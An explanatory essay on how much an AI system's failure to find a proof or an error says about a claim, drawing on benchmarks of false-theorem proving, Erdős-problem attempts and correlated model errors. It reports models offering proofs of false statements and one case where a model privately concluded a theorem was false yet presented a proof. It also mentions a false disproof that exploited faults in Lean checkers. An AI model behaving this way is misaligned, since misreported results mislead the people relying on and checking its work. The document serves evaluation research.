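In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center published a precise conjecture of this kind. Take a circuit that scrambles strings of 30 bits reversibly. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaved randomly, about a thousand of them would produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. If none do, the circuit presumably has some special structure. Roughly, the conjecture is that every such circuit, of any size, has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for nearly all random circuits the program would accept no explanation. The explanation needn't prove that none of the inputs produce such an output, which may have no short proof.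 If the conjecture is false, some extremely unlikely patterns have no explanation of this kind, and even a perfect search for one would fail although the pattern was real.

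## What an AI system's failed search for a proof or an error shows

A tester can give an AI system hundreds of claims whose truth the tester already knows, and count how often the system produces a justification. Let $a$ be the chance that it produces one the evaluator finds acceptable if the claim is true, and $b$ the same chance if the claim is false. For a claim that starts at 50%,

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{success})=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad P(\text{true}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

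The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical systems.

| System | $a$ | $b$ | Claim true after success | Claim true after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly able and selective | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |
| Rarely finds anything | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% | 49% |
| Can argue for almost anything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |

The second system provides strong evidence when it succeeds and almost none when it fails, like an expedition looking for intermediate fossils. The third system's failures are more informative than its successes. When $a$ is larger than $b$, failure is more informative than success exactly when $(1-b)/(1-a)$ exceeds $a/b$, which simplifies to $a+b>1$. But an evaluator would seldom see the third system fail, since it finds an argument for 92.5% of an even mix of true and false claims.

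Programming offers a real case like the third system. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 requests that no code could satisfy. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. The other 15% were reasonable answers, such as correcting a misspelled name. On requests that code could satisfy, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. If possible and impossible requests are equally likely beforehand, a refusal makes it over 99% likely that the request was impossible, while any other response makes it only 59% likely that the request was possible. A refusal is clearly strong evidence, though its exact strength is uncertain because the estimate depends on that single mistake.

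### How often models "prove" false statements

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) estimated $b$ for mathematics. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5 mini turn each into a plausible but false statement. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then reworded or discarded the weak ones, which left 504. One original problem is to find every function of a certain kind that satisfies $f(xy+c)=f(x)+f(y)$. The only solution is the function that is zero everywhere, but the altered problem is to prove that another one exists.

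GPT-5 offered proofs of 29% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of 70%. The rate was higher for harder problems. When the original problem asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions if it could solve the original and 47.7% if it couldn't. An estimate of $b$ from easy claims is therefore likely to be too low for hard ones.

Instructions also affect the rate of false proofs. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before starting, its rate fell by 34 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from responses that proved the true theorem without saying that the original statement was wrong. Those responses are better mathematics, but a reader who doesn't compare the two statements could still believe the false one. The researchers also led models to treat a false theorem as one they had generated themselves, and the rate of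 false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. This is a concern for AI systems that try to prove their own conjectures.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from an overlapping team, describes a similar test at research level. It uses 87 statements from the abstracts of papers that appeared between February and April 2026, each changed so that it is false if the paper is right. The table shows the results beside the same models' scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The figures in the last column are for an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the statement is true and can't check the proof. They are upper limits because they assume that the model would always offer a proof of a true statement ($a=1$).

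| Model | Olympiad score | False statements it claimed to prove | Chance a statement is true after a claimed proof, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 86.3% | 54% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 90.8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% | 51% |

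GPT-5.4 solved the olympiad almost perfectly and still claimed to prove most of the false statements, so skill at proving doesn't guarantee a low $b$. GPT-5.5 did much better, and the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since may have even lower rates.

These percentages count all attempted proofs, including those that would convince no one. $b$ is smaller for a reader who can find some of the flaws. For example, if a reader rejects 70% of GPT-5.4's flawed proofs and none of its sound ones, $b$ falls from 62% to 19%, and the upper limit in the last column rises from 62% to 84%.

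A model can also present a failed search as a success. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its working text that a theorem could not be true, but then gave a plausible-looking proof of it as its final answer. Someone who read only the answer would have missed that conclusion, which was the most useful result of the search.

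### How often models find the proofs that exist

Recent theorems give a direct estimate of $a$, because they have already been proved. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes 41 such theorems for models to prove in Lean, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17% of them. Lean almost never accepts a proof of a false statement, so $b$ is close to zero and a success is nearly conclusive. A failure only lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 45%.

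Open problems are harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved statements associated with Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. Each model had one attempt per statement, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, to write a proof or a disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two statements, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra eventually settled five, while 172 attempts on most of the others failed.

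Those 172 failures are very little evidence about whether the statements are true. Astra was looking for disproofs as well as proofs, so if both were equally hard to find, failing to find either leaves the odds that a statement is true unchanged. The failures were also weak evidence that AI couldn't solve the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's October release. So within two months, somebody had found a proof or disproof for at least 12 of the 63 statements that Astra had failed to settle.

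Even the same model's results varied between attempts. Astra solved problem 74 on all six tries but problems 548 and 571 on only one try in three, so a single attempt at problem 548 would probably have failed. Some attempts may also have failed at writing the Lean proof, because a model can have the right idea and still run out of money while formalising the background theory.

The choice of problems matters at least as much as the choice of model. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that in June 2026 AI systems essentially solved six or seven of the ten research problems in the second round of First Proof, but also produced a great deal of worthless text. These proofs were informal. An evaluator who took $a$ from First Proof would give far too much weight to a failure on one of Bloom's 68 statements.

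International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that, for its October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts settled one problem, the success rate was about 9%. The real rate was higher if the company left out lesser results. The effort was also modest, averaging three hours' worth of computing per solution, mostly with a single prompt, according to thezvi. That prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was "open", which probably raises $a$ but may also raise $b$.

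Companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Without the denominator, outsiders cannot estimate $a$, so they cannot tell what the same system's failure means.

### When a checker finds no error

A clean report on an argument is also a failed search, this time for a flaw. Suppose a checker never objects to a sound argument and catches a share $d$ of unsound ones. If half of all arguments are sound, then

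$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{no error found})=\frac{1}{1+(1-d)}$$

| Checks | Unsound arguments that pass | Chance the argument is sound after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 80% | 20% | 83% |
| One check that catches 11% | 89% | 53% |
| Ten independent checks that each catch 11% | 31% | 76% |
| Ten checks that each catch 11% and miss the same errors | 89% | 53% |

The detection rates of 11% and 80% are close to those Xu and colleagues measured, which were 9 to 13% for small models checking their own olympiad answers and 82 to 91% for public tests of programs. With an 11% detection rate, 26 independent checks would have to find no error for the chance of soundness to reach 95%, but with an 80% rate, two would be enough.

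Real checkers probably fall between complete independence and complete overlap. Suppose 78% of unsound arguments contain only errors that none of the available checkers can see, and each checker catches half of the rest. Each checker then detects 11% of unsound arguments. Ten of them together catch practically all the visible errors, but a clean report from all ten still raises the chance of soundness only to 56%. A hundred more checkers of the same kind would leave it at 56%, because they would all miss the same errors.

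### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Most measurements of how much models' errors overlap come from models answering questions rather than checking arguments. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The vote would have done much better if the models had erred independently. Fifteen independent models that are each right 75% of the time would have a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

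*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, but when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

Forecasting shows how much this can cost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of $r$, their average is as good as the average of

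$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of additional models like them would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

A second model can be a useful check even if it chooses the same wrong option as the first whenever both are wrong, because the two may seldom be wrong about the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this. It takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

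There is less evidence about how AI systems check work, but it supports the same conclusion. One finding is that nine AI judges were worth about as much as two independent ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, three models graded olympiad solutions that people also reviewed. The reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47.0% of the marks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1% and Claude itself gave them 58.9%. Gemini and Claude also both graded Gemini's solutions too generously, although the two models come from different companies. GPT-5.4's totals matched the reviewers' totals for both sets of solutions.

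Different models can also make the same false objection. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, discovered with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. minimaxir (2026) informally asked a range of models whether the counterexample was valid. Seven confirmed it, but five rejected it, all claiming that the determinant was not constant. A computer algebra program can settle that point by expanding the determinant. Because the five rejections share one mistaken objection, counting them as separate votes would overstate the evidence against the counterexample.

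### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

A problem listed as open is one for which a search has failed to find a solution. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on Bloom's website. The model had only found results that were already known, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researcher announced GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On the website, "open" meant that Bloom did not know of a published solution, although solutions to these problems had been published.

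One person cannot know every paper related to hundreds of problems, so we should expect a few such gaps. Suppose 500 problems on a list have published solutions and the list's keeper knows of 98% of them. The list then wrongly describes 10 problems as open. If another 650 really are open, 98.5% of the problems listed as open are listed correctly.

The label is much less reliable for problems that an AI system appears to have solved, because finding an existing solution is usually far easier than producing a new one. If the system finds 8 of the 10 overlooked solutions and solves 2 of the 650 truly open problems, 8 of its 10 apparent breakthroughs had already been published. OpenAI's staff apparently assumed the label was just as reliable for the problems GPT-5 had just answered as for the rest.

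GPT-5's literature search was still useful. When a model finds a paper that solves a problem, a mathematician can read the paper, so finding it is strong evidence that a solution exists. A search that finds no paper is weaker evidence that no solution exists, because the solution may use different terminology or appear as a remark in a paper about something else. An overlooked solution is less likely for a famous problem that specialists have studied for decades, because more people have looked for one. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even then it can be hard to judge how much of an AI system's solution was already in the literature.

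### What an evaluator should ask for

An evaluator should ask the system, in separate sessions, to prove the claim and to refute it. For the system that can argue for almost anything, finding an argument in favour raises the probability that the claim is true only to 51%. If the system also fails to find an argument against the claim, the probability rises to 68%, assuming that the two attempts are independent and that the system is equally good at both tasks. This system succeeds on exactly one side for only 14% of claims. For nearly all the others, it argues successfully for both sides, which is no evidence about the claim but shows that the system readily argues for false claims. For the selective system in the first table, finding an argument for the claim and none against it raises the probability to 93%.

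Using a different model to attempt the refutation may help. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them, which exposed three false claims. This was a single worked example, and nobody knows how many errors remained. Koren also gives weight to two separate runs arriving at the same unusual formula, but Claude Opus 4.8 drove both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people would be.

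A report that a checker found nothing should come with a detection rate, measured on arguments of similar difficulty and length, and preferably on real mistakes, since planted ones may be easier to find. When no such measurement exists, comparing two checkers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a long manuscript and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second checker found half of the first one's errors, so its 10 are probably about half of the total. That suggests 20 errors, of which the two found 16, leaving 4. If both checkers tend to miss the same errors, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate of 4 will be too low.

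The evaluator also needs to know how often a second checker catches what the first one misses. Suppose the first catches 80% of unsound arguments. A similar model might also catch 80% on its own but only 10% of those that got past the first, so a clean report from both raises the chance of soundness from 83% to just 85%. A numerical test that catches only 40% of unsound arguments, but does so independently of the first checker, raises it to 89%. Against ordinary mistakes, a weaker checker that works differently can therefore help more than a second copy of a strong one. Using different methods doesn't fully protect against a deliberate search for weaknesses, since the false Collatz disproof exploited a separate fault in each of two Lean checkers.
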